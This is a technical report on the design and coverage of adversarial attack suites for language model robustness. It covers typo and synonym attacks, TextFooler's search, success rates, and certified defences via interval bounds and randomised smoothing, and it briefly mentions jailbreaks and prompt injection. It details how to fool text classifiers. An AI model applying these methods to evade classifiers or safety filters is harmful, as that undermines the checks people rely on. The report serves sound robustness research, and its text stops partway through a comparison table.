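# Coverage and design of adversarial attack test suites for language model robustness

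## Textual attacks and the suites built from them

A textual adversarial attack changes a piece of text, without changing the right answer, in search of a version that a language model gets wrong. Researchers use such attacks to measure robustness, or how well a model's performance holds up when its input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. The idea came from computer vision. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) trace it to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that tiny changes to an image's pixels could make a classifier misname the picture while human judgement stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first such attack on neural networks that process text.

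A test suite collects several attacks, or texts that attacks have already produced, and adds rules for scoring a model on them. People can misspell, reword or pad a sentence in more ways than any suite could include, so every suite samples from a larger space, and its coverage is how much of that space it tests. A coverage figure means little without a defined space and unit of counting. For example, a suite of ten attacks that all swap synonyms covers only one kind of edit.

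### Basic terms

A perturbation is a change to an input text that should not change the correct answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a sentiment classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google, that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it rated the phrase as negative with 100% confidence. The table shows that swap alongside three invented edits of the same phrase.

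| Kind of edit | Text |
| --- | --- |
| None | Perfect performance by the actor |
| Typo | Perfcet performance by the actor |
| Synonym | Spotless performance by the actor |
| Added sentence | Perfect performance by the actor. The film runs for two hours. |
| Paraphrase | The actor performed perfectly |

Attacks that make the same kind of edit form an attack family. A perturbed text on which the model fails is an adversarial example, provided that the correct answer has not changed. This condition is called validity, and it has to be judged by people or by an automatic substitute that someone has checked. For example, if an attack replaces "perfect" with "passable", a classifier that no longer rates the text as positive may be right.

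The attack success rate is the share of a model's correct answers that an attack turns into errors. If a model has accuracy A before the attack and B after it, the rate is (A − B) / A. In *DA3*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked a BERT classifier that correctly labelled 92.43% of a set of film-review sentences. TextFooler, a synonym-substitution attack, cut its accuracy to 4.47%, a success rate of (92.43 − 4.47) / 92.43 = 95.16%.

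Robust accuracy is stricter because it counts an item only if the model answers correctly under every attack in the set. The same classifier's accuracy was 16.74% under DeepWordBug and 29.01% under TextBugger, two attacks that misspell words. Its robust accuracy against all three attacks is therefore at most 4.47%, its accuracy under TextFooler. The figure is lower if either misspelling attack made the classifier get a sentence wrong that it got right under TextFooler. The separate averages are not enough to determine whether this happened.

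### Why "the same text" needs a definition

Pixel values are continuous, so an attacker who works on images can define a small change with one number, a limit ε on how much any pixel's value may change. If ε is small enough, a person sees the same picture.

Text has no equivalent of the numerical limit on pixel changes used in image attacks. Zhang and colleagues explain that characters and words are discrete, so no sequence of ever smaller steps leads from "perfect" to "spotless". Readers can also see the edit, and a spelling checker may undo it before the model receives the text. Even a small edit can reverse the meaning, as when deleting "not" changes a review's verdict, whereas altering single pixels in a picture of a cat does not turn it into another animal.

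Two different strings can always be distinguished, so the attacker has to specify which differences are acceptable. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the possible requirements into semantics, grammaticality, overlap and non-suspicion, and illustrates them with variants of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" fails on semantics because the line is still grammatical but means something different. "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning but fails on grammaticality. An overlap requirement limits how many characters may differ. "Am I gonna compare thee" fails on non-suspicion because a reader would guess that someone had tampered with the line. Which requirements apply depends on the attacker's purpose. A plagiarist needs grammatical prose, while people sharing an illegal PDF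 may not care that it looks altered.

An attack's success rate depends heavily on how strictly it limits changes to the text. When Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened these limits to agree with human judgement, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Whether a perturbation is valid depends on the task as well as the text. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a suite for current language models, accounts for this by accepting perturbations that neither change the expected answer nor remove information needed to reach it. An obvious misspelling can meet this rule but fail a test for grammar or non-suspicion.

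### Tokens

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as the letters a reader sees. A program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens before the model processes it. A common word is often a single token, while an unfamiliar string breaks into several.

One wrong letter can therefore change how a whole word is split into tokens. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but the typo "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". In *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how tokenizers affect model behaviour, the misspelling "doctro" splits into "doc" and "tro". Such noise tended to affect tokenizers that store many whole words more than those that already worked with smaller pieces. Older classifiers looked words up in a dictionary and, as Li, Ji and colleagues (2018)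 point out in *TextBugger*, gave every word outside it the same "unknown" representation, so a misspelling in effect deleted the word.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how much an edit disturbs a text by counting the tokens that change. At equal corruption rates, random character replacement changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words did. Part of this gap arises because the same rate affects more words when it is applied to characters. If each character has a 10% chance of replacement, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one wrong letter, while word dropout at the same rate removes only one word in ten. The ratio therefore doesn't show how the effect of one typo compares with that of one missing word. The damage also depends on the tokenizer. Across nine sentence-embedding models, the degradation curves varied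 by about 2% under word dropout and 14% under character noise.

A scrambled token sequence doesn't always produce a wrong answer. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) gave models school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B still solved 93.0% of them, compared with 95.6% with normal tokens. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Tokenization explains how a typo can greatly change a model's input, but how much accuracy drops as a result depends on the model.

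### The four parts of an attack

TextAttack, a Python toolkit from 2020, reproduces 16 published attacks by assembling each from four parts. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by checking whether the classifier now gives any wrong label. The transformation generates possible edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym or swapping neighbouring letters. The constraints exclude edits that change the original text too much, and the search method selects which of the remaining edits to try and in what order.

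Attacks need a search method because the number of possible perturbed texts grows exponentially with length. A text of W words with T substitutes each has (T + 1)^W − 1 perturbed versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). With ten substitutes per word, the five-word phrase about the actor has 161,050, and a twenty-word sentence has more than 10^20. A common shortcut is greedy search with word importance ranking. The attack deletes words one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next, and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the word whose deletion lowered confidence most, it tries each substitute, keeps the one that lowers confidence furthest, and moves on to the next most important word until the label flips or the words run out. For the five-word phrase, this takes at most 5 deletions and 50 substitutions.

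Separating an attack into parts lets researchers change one part and keep the rest fixed. Yoo and colleagues did this with attacks on a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews. Each cell below shows the attack success rate, with the average number of queries to the model in brackets. The columns differ in the source of substitute words (neighbours in a word embedding, or the lexical databases HowNet and WordNet) and partly in the constraints.

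| Search method | Embedding neighbours | HowNet | WordNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy, words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
| Beam search, 8 candidates kept | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Particle swarm, 60 candidates | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

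In the first column, replacing the ranked greedy search with particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of candidate texts, raised success by 13.5 points but needed about a hundred times as many queries. Keeping the greedy search and switching to HowNet raised success by 58 points with less than twice as many queries. Much of an attack's apparent strength can therefore come from the edits its designers allow. The TextAttack documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly because their constraints differ.

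The same decomposition shows that some attacks are closely related. In the toolkit's listing, DeepWordBug and TextBugger both insert, delete, swap and substitute characters, use ranked greedy search, and can be run with any wrong label as the goal. They differ in their constraints. DeepWordBug limits the number of single-character changes, while TextBugger requires the original and altered sentences to have similar encodings. A suite that runs both attacks in this form therefore gets only one transformation from them.

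### Chance, search and adaptation

A random perturbation is an edit sampled without using the model's response. Brittlebench makes its typos this way, with a default probability of 0.5 for each word and each character. A searched attack queries the model and keeps the edits that worsen its performance. The random-order attack in the table above is still a searched attack, because it chooses the most damaging substitute for each word it reaches.

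An adaptive attack uses the model's responses to choose its next attempt. A synonym search run live against its target is adaptive in a narrow sense, since it can only choose from a list of synonyms. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) considers a stronger attacker, who changes the whole strategy to counter a particular defence and spends considerable resources on it. The paper covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out content a model should refuse, and prompt injections, which plant malicious instructions in material the model reads. The distinction between adaptive attacks and static tests, whose texts exist before anyone has seen the model, also applies to ordinary tasks. If a suite stores the texts that a search produced against one model and gives them to another, the second model faces a static test, even though the original search was adaptive.

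The same edit, such as swapping two letters, can be a mistake or an attack. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) distinguishes typing errors and faulty text scans, which deployed systems receive every day, from edits that someone selects to optimise an objective. Some edits are plainly adversarial. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, inserted invisible control characters after every character of an exam question to spoil the answers of anyone who cheated by pasting it into a model. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the difference but call both kinds of text "adversarial prompts", and use attacks found by search to imitate users' mistakes. Such a search can find a plausible typo that breaks a model, but it discards the harmless ones, so it can't measure how often users' typos break the model.

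### Labels for the level of an edit

Papers usually sort attacks into levels, such as character, word and sentence, but they define the levels differently. The original TextBugger, by Li and colleagues, has five edits, which turn "foolish" into "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly". The first four are character edits and the last is a word substitution. *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE), a benchmark by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), classifies TextBugger's typos as word-level perturbation because the attack picks out important words and replaces them with misspelt ones. PromptRobust puts the same attack at character level. Brittlebench places typos under "word manipulation", along with split words, merged words and extra spaces.

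The label "word-level" can mislead readers. AdvGLUE counts 2,546 test items as word-level, but 933 of them are typos, so a reader who takes the category to mean synonyms is wrong about more than a third of it. Zhu and colleagues found word-level attacks the most damaging in their suite, and Romanou and colleagues report drops of several points from word-level changes even in the largest models they tested. The first finding does not confirm the second, because it concerns replaced words and the second concerns mostly misspellings and spacing.

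The rest of this report names attack families by the type of edit: changing characters, changing whole words, adding text, or rewording a complete sentence. The original TextBugger therefore spans two families, and a misspelt word counts as a character edit even if it has a different label in its suite.

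## What a set of attacks can show about attacks it leaves out

Because the number of perturbed texts grows exponentially with length, testers can try only a few of them. Even a strict limit on the number of edits leaves a large space. In a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word, the number of variants with at most four replaced words is

20 × 5 + 190 × 5² + 1,140 × 5³ + 4,845 × 5⁴ = 3,175,475

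or about 3.2 million. Here 20, 190, 1,140 and 4,845 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two, three or four words out of 20.

The number of variants grows just as fast with character edits. In a 100-character sentence, with an alphabet of 96 symbols, an attacker making one edit can replace a character (9,500 variants), insert one (9,596) or delete one (at most 100), for a total of about 19,000 variants. Two edits give over 100 million. An attacker who can combine families could also add one typo to each of the 3.2 million synonym variants, which gives roughly 60 billion texts. Testers can choose a sample in which every pair of edit types occurs together at least once, a design called a covering array, but almost all of the individual texts remain untested.

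A real text can have too many variants to test them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) allowed up to eight similar words in place of each word of a film review. The median number of variants per review was 10^31 and the maximum was 10^271. A short text under tight rules can have few enough variants to test every one. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted 2,951 variants of "you 've seen them a million times" when they allowed up to three typos, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard.

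### Failure rates and worst cases

A tester may want to know how often a model fails on edits drawn from a stated distribution, or whether any allowed edit makes it fail. Random sampling works well for estimating the failure rate, even when the number of possible edits is huge, because the precision depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on the number of possible edits. Suppose a tester draws 300 random edits of one text from the distribution and the model handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate for that text is no higher than about 1%.

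That bound holds only for the distribution the tester sampled. Three hundred random synonym swaps give no bound on the failure rate under typos. Doubling the probability of a typo also changes the distribution, so the tester would need a new sample.

Establishing whether any edit breaks the model is much harder. A 1% failure rate across 3.2 million variants means about 32,000 failures, and an attacker needs only one. With 100 independent random tries, the attacker's probability of success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A search guided by the model's responses may need far fewer tries.

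The way failures are spread over the texts also matters. A tester who draws one variant from each of many texts may find a 1% failure rate. If every text fails on 1% of its variants, an attacker who tries 100 random variants of each text would break about 63% of the texts. If instead one text in a hundred fails on all its variants and the rest never fail, the same attacker would break only 1%. The tester needs repeated draws from the same texts to tell these cases apart.

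Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derived formal guarantees about random prompt changes for three current open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took classification tasks on which random changes lowered accuracy and drew 200 changes per example, either to the prompt's formatting or to its text (typos, markup, and invisible or look-alike characters). Their method measures the margin by which the correct answer's score leads the others. If this margin exceeds the average shift that the changes cause, plus an allowance for variation, at most 10% of the changed prompts can produce an error.

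Only 8% to 32% of examples qualified, depending on the model and the kind of change. Correcting for the average shift in the model's outputs raised the range to 14% to 64%. The method is conservative, since accuracy on the changed versions of qualifying examples was close to 100%. But it guarantees very little against an attacker, because a prompt that failed on 10% of its random changes would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 independent tries.

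### How omitted families affect the score

Call the share of items that an attack family fails to break the model's survival rate under that family. Write R_c for the survival rate under family c, S for the set of families in a suite, and C for the set of all families an attacker could use. Then

min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

because adding numbers to a list can't raise its minimum. If a model survives word substitution on 80% of items and character edits on 70%, its worst tested result is 70%. Suppose the suite omitted paraphrase. A survival rate of 90% under paraphrase would leave the worst result at 70%, while a rate of 40% would lower it to 40%. Leaving out a family can therefore make the model look better than it is, but never worse.

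Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give this inequality for prompt injection in *AUTOPI*. The same reasoning applies when an attacker gets a bigger budget within one family, since any attack possible with two edits is also possible with three. Maloyan's thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), accordingly treats attack success rate as an estimate of vulnerability to a fixed attack family only.

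A suite that reports only an average over its attacks can raise a model's score by including weak ones. If a model survives two attack families on 80% and 70% of items, its average is 75%. Adding a weak family that it survives on 95% of items raises the average to about 82%, even though the model hasn't changed and the attacker has gained an option.

The inequality also assumes that each R_c comes from the best possible attack in its family. A weak search misses failures, so it overstates survival even for the families a suite includes. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023) give an example from computer vision in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. They re-tested models that earlier researchers had presented as robust, using a more varied set of attacks with more search steps, and scored each image by its worst result under any of them. They found that the models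 were not robust at all. Attacks on the networks' internal representations, which the earlier evaluation lacked, were crucial to this finding.

Robust accuracy also scores each item by its worst result under any attack, so it depends on how many items the attacks break in common. Suppose a model answers 100 items correctly, word attacks break 20 of them and character attacks break 30. The model withstands both attacks on 70 items if character attacks break all 20 that word attacks break, but on only 50 if the attacks have no broken items in common.

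| Items broken by both | Items broken by at least one | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 70% |
| 6 | 44 | 56% |
| 0 | 50 | 50% |

The middle row shows the expected result if the two families broke items independently (20% of 30 is 6). If a suite publishes only the two success rates, a reader can tell only that between 50% and 70% of items survive both attacks, whereas item-by-item results give the exact share. Neither shows how many items an untested family would break. If 56 items survive both attacks, a paraphrase attack might break none or all of them.

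### Proving robustness to every edit in a set

Certified robustness replaces sampling with a proof that no edit in a stated set can change the model's output. Researchers mostly prove this with interval bounds or randomised smoothing.

An interval bound gives a range that contains the model's values for all the variants. For example, a toy classifier might give each word a number, add the numbers and label a phrase positive if the total is above zero. The first word and its synonyms have the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and the second word and its synonym have −0.2 and −0.4. The first position then lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the second between −0.4 and −0.2, and the total between 0.1 and 0.7. The total is always positive, so all six combinations get the same label, and there is no need to run each one. For a real network, Jia and colleagues compute such a range for every coordinate of each word's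 vector and then for every later layer, up to the final scores.

The ranges also contain values that no actual word produces, so the method may fail to prove that a robust model is robust. Training can reduce this excess. Jia and colleagues trained small networks to keep the worst-case bound low, then attacked them with word substitutions. Under attack, these networks classified 75% of film reviews correctly, compared with 8% for normally trained networks and 35% for networks trained on extra perturbed copies of the data.

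Huang, Stanforth and colleagues distinguish three measures of accuracy. Accuracy under a search is the highest, because the search can miss failures. Accuracy under exhaustive testing is exact. Verified accuracy is the lowest, because loose bounds leave some safe texts unverified. An attack suite measures only the first, so the true worst-case accuracy over the same edits may be lower than the suite's score.

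Interval bounds have not scaled to large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT, because the ranges widen exponentially with the number of layers. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) still certified comparatively small classifiers with a related method. They also point out that most certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, but a real attacker need not keep to that list.

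### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the model as a black box, so the model's depth doesn't matter. The defender makes many noisy copies of a text, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. If two texts are similar, many of their noisy copies are identical, which limits how much the votes can differ.

One version hides random words. Suppose each copy of a 20-word sentence shows only four words. An attacker who changes one word affects just the copies that show it, which are 4/20 or 20% of the total. Changing d words affects a share of

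1 − C(20 − d, 4) / C(20, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. This is 36.8% for two words and 50.9% for three. If the label "positive" wins 95% of the votes on the original, it must keep at least 58.2% after any two changes, which is still a majority. After three changes it could fall to 44.1%. The certified radius, the largest number of changes for which the label is guaranteed, is therefore two.

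In this version, the replacement words can be anything, including typos, as long as the sentence keeps the same number of words in the same positions. Other versions have narrower guarantees. *SAFER* (2020) makes its noisy copies by randomly replacing words with synonyms, and its proof holds only for substitutions from its synonym lists.

Smoothing has drawbacks that a plain test doesn't. The model has to label texts well with most of the words missing, or the vote will be too close to certify anything. The guarantee covers only the whole voting procedure, not a model deployed without it. The vote shares are estimated from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 noisy copies of each text to reach 99.9% confidence.

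Recent work extends the method to large language models, with small radii. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certified GPT-3.5 at 95% confidence, using 1,000 copies of each text. The average radius was 1.6 words on film-review sentences, 3.5 on news articles and 1.2 on school mathematics problems. These figures need some caution, partly because the hidden-word argument requires the original and attacked texts to produce identical copies once the changed words are hidden. CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the hidden words, which an attacker may have altered, so the copies may differ. Its bound therefore relies on an extra factor for how stable the predictions remain. The radius also refers to a shortened text from which a language model has already removed the less informative words, and an edit to the original could change which words it removes.

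In a separate test of the same defence on another model, Vicuna, DeepWordBug still overturned 31% of the correct answers on film-review sentences, and TextBugger overturned 41%. The attacks could change more words than the certificates' radius allowed, so these results don't contradict the certificates.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of counting to certify how many tokens an attacker can edit before a classifier's "safe" or "harmful" verdict might change. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives lower bounds on the robustness of randomised defences to attacks within a set distance of the original prompt.

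All of these outputs are labels or short answers, so they can be combined across copies by voting. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that standard smoothing has no equivalent for free-form text, where two good answers rarely match word for word. The paper also says that smoothing usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which takes a lot of computation with a large model.

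### What a certificate leaves out

Text-CRS attempted to cover more kinds of edit. It certifies BERT and a smaller recurrent network against synonym substitution and against the reordering, insertion and deletion of words, using a different form of noise for each kind of edit. Across three datasets, its best certified accuracy averaged 90.2%, close to the 91.2% of the undefended models.

Without a certificate, a model may classify an attacked text correctly or incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues collected texts that had fooled undefended models through reordering, insertion or deletion. SAFER, an earlier method, certified none of them because its proof covers only substitution, but it still classified between 67% and 80% of them correctly on average, depending on the attack.

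Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaptDel* that even the broader certificates, from methods like Text-CRS, usually fail to cover a single arbitrary insertion or deletion because they measure distance between word vectors. AdaptDel counts edits directly. It certifies RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, against any combination of token insertions, deletions and substitutions up to a total number. For some datasets, its typical certified region contains up to 10^30 times as many texts as those of earlier methods.

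When a model reads text and images together, an attacker can stay within the certified limit for each and still exceed what the defender can guarantee for the pair, as Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. A defender who wants protection against combined edits therefore needs a proof that covers the combination.

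Nearly all of this work excludes paraphrase. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues do so explicitly, and a certificate for synonym swaps can't include it, because the proof covers only sentences with the same word order and a listed word in each position. "The actor performed perfectly" is not among the variants of "Perfect performance by the actor", so the proof holds however the model behaves on it.

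A larger edit distance doesn't solve the problem. AdaptDel acknowledges that counting edits is only a proxy for sameness of meaning, and it is a poor one for these two phrases. Turning one into the other takes five word insertions, deletions or substitutions, but a single substitution produces "Terrible performance by the actor", which should get the opposite label. Five substitutions can turn the original into any five-word phrase, so a certificate wide enough to include the paraphrase would require the classifier to give every five-word phrase the same label.

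## TextFooler and other word-substitution attacks

TextFooler and similar attacks from 2018 to 2020 make up the usual small set of word-level attacks. They replace individual words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its label. Their published success rates come from tests on BERT and on smaller, older networks, so they don't predict how often a model released in 2026 would fail.

### How TextFooler works

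Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?* The attacker can send texts to the classifier and read its confidence in each label, but can't see its weights or training data. One example in the paper starts from a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

TextFooler first ranks the words by how much their deletion lowers the classifier's confidence. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

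| Deleted word | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | |
| contrived | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| totally | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| situations | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| characters | 0.90 | 0.02 |

If a deletion flips the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. If deleting "contrived" had lowered the confidence in "negative" to 0.40, the word's importance score would have been (0.92 − 0.40) + (0.60 − 0.08) = 1.04. The attack then removes common function words such as "the" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

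To replace "contrived", TextFooler fetches up to 50 neighbours from a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. The embedding is "counter-fitted", meaning its makers adjusted it to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. Neighbours must reach a minimum cosine similarity to the original word, a measure that equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues give this minimum as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues report 0.5.

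TextFooler then keeps only substitutes that are the same part of speech as the original word and that leave the sentence similar enough to how it was before the swap. It measures this similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers.

The attack then queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence the most and moves on to the next word. In the example, "engineered" might lower the confidence in "negative" to 0.71, "fully" to 0.58 and "circumstances" to 0.46, which flips the label. The finished text, as given in the paper, is "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

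### Results on BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per task. BERT's accuracy fell below 20% on every task.

| Task | Average words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
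| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Fake-news detection | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% |

In the entailment tasks, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The lengths and results in the table are for attacks on the second sentence. On film-review sentences, the attack changed about three words and used 166 queries on average. The fake-news figure covers both labels, but Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake and much harder to make it label a fake article as real.

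### What the related attacks change

The other five attacks differ from TextFooler in where they get substitutes, how they filter them and how they search.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Main filters | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic attack | 8 nearest neighbours in an embedding | Fit with surrounding words | Evolving population |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None on similarity | Ranked greedy |
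| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbours in an embedding | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Ranked greedy |
| SememePSO | HowNet words with the same units of meaning | Part of speech | Particle swarm |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions with the word visible | Antonyms (sentiment tasks), loose sentence similarity | Ranked greedy |
| BAE | BERT's predictions with the word hidden | Part of speech, sentence similarity | Ranked greedy |

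The genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) is the oldest of the six. It starts with 60 versions of a text, each with one word replaced. In each of up to 20 rounds, it combines pairs of "parent" versions, taking each word at random from one of the two, and then replaces one more word. Versions that raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong label are more likely to become parents.

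*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that greedily replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. Unlike TextFooler, PWWS does not check sentence similarity.

SememePSO widens the choice of substitutes by using HowNet, a database that describes word senses with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if each has a sense described by the same sememes. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, found that this gave about 11 substitutes per word in film-review sentences, compared with about 3 from WordNet. In one sentence, WordNet had no synonym for "pie", whereas HowNet offered "cheese", "ham", "chocolate" and dozens more. Most of these are other foods, so swapping one in may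 preserve a review's verdict but changes what the review describes.

BERT-Attack and BAE both use a copy of BERT to generate replacements that suit the context. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible because hiding it loses too much information. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", for example, "dog" would fit just as well. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word and relies on the sentence encoder to reject suggestions such as "bad" for "good".

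BAE can insert words as well as replace them, while the other five attacks only replace them. On film-review sentences, replacement alone left BERT with 44.1% accuracy. When the attack could either replace a word or insert one beside it, accuracy fell to 20.3%. This wider attack succeeded on 24.3% of all test items where replacement alone had failed, so a test using only replacement would have counted those items as robust.

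Apart from these insertions, every attack in the table keeps the number and order of the words. None of them misspells a word, adds a sentence or rearranges a clause. A suite with all six attacks has three search methods and several word lists, but only two kinds of edit, word substitution and word insertion.

### How much the search contributes

Jin and colleagues tested how much TextFooler's word ranking helps by choosing the words to replace at random, while keeping the share of changed words and the replacement step the same.

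| Task | BERT's accuracy, ranked words | BERT's accuracy, random words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On film-review sentences, the success rate falls from 87% to 21%. The random version still queries the classifier to find the most damaging substitute for each word it reaches. Swaps chosen without queries would probably succeed even less often, so a test with random synonyms can't replace TextFooler.

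The ranking mattered less in BERT-Attack. On MultiNLI, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy under attack of 7.9% when the most important words were replaced first, 20.2% when words were chosen at random and 27.2% when the least important words came first. But the random version changed 12.2% of the words, compared with 8.8% for the ranked version. An attacker allowed enough edits will eventually reach the important words in any order, so ranking probably helps most when the limit on edits is tight.

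Alzantot and colleagues compared their genetic search with a greedy version that made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen words. The greedy version succeeded against a small recurrent network on 52% of full film reviews, and the genetic search succeeded on 97%.

Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, so their search appeared to be better. Morris and colleagues tested this by running both searches under the same constraints against BERT on film-review sentences. Each cell shows the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets.

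| Constraints | TextFooler's greedy search | Genetic search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% (77) | 95.0% (3,226) |
| Stricter | 10.6% (27) | 12.0% (4,432) |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of constraints but used far more queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from looser rules about which substitutes to accept. Changing the search shifted the success rate by less than 4 points, while changing the constraints shifted it by more than 80. TextFooler's high scores therefore depend on using the classifier's responses to guide the search, and even more on a loose definition of a synonym.

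A search also tailors its edits to the model it attacks. Jin and colleagues tested BERT on film reviews that had fooled a small convolutional network, and it classified 90.2% correctly. Attacks transferred better between models on SNLI, where BERT correctly classified 67.7% of the texts that had fooled another model. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) compared the three best of six attacks and found that TextFooler's texts transferred worst to BERT. They suggest that TextFooler changes as little as possible and so leaves a text only just past the target classifier's decision boundary, where another classifier may still label it correctly. A suite of stored TextFooler texts is therefore a weaker test than running the attack directly on the model being tested.

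### What people think of the edited texts

To check validity, Jin and colleagues asked two people to label edited texts. The labels matched those of the original texts for 92% of film-review sentences and 85% of SNLI items. Other researchers asked different questions and reached much less favourable conclusions.

Garg and Ramakrishnan also asked three annotators for labels, but included unedited texts as a baseline. Across three review datasets, the annotators gave the expected label to 90% to 96% of the originals and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's versions, so the edits added to a normal level of disagreement.

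Morris and colleagues showed people the original and altered texts and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4. Jin and colleagues had asked instead whether the two texts were similar, and got a score of 0.91 out of 1 on film-review sentences. Morris and colleagues argue that readers may call two sentences "similar" because most of the words match, even when the few changed words alter the meaning.

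In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had raters judge individual word swaps, 100 from each of four attacks. Raters saw a short extract with one changed word highlighted and rated whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Study | What people saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
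| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jin and colleagues | Edited text | Correct label | 92% and 85% agreement |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan | Edited text | Correct sentiment | 79% to 83% as expected |
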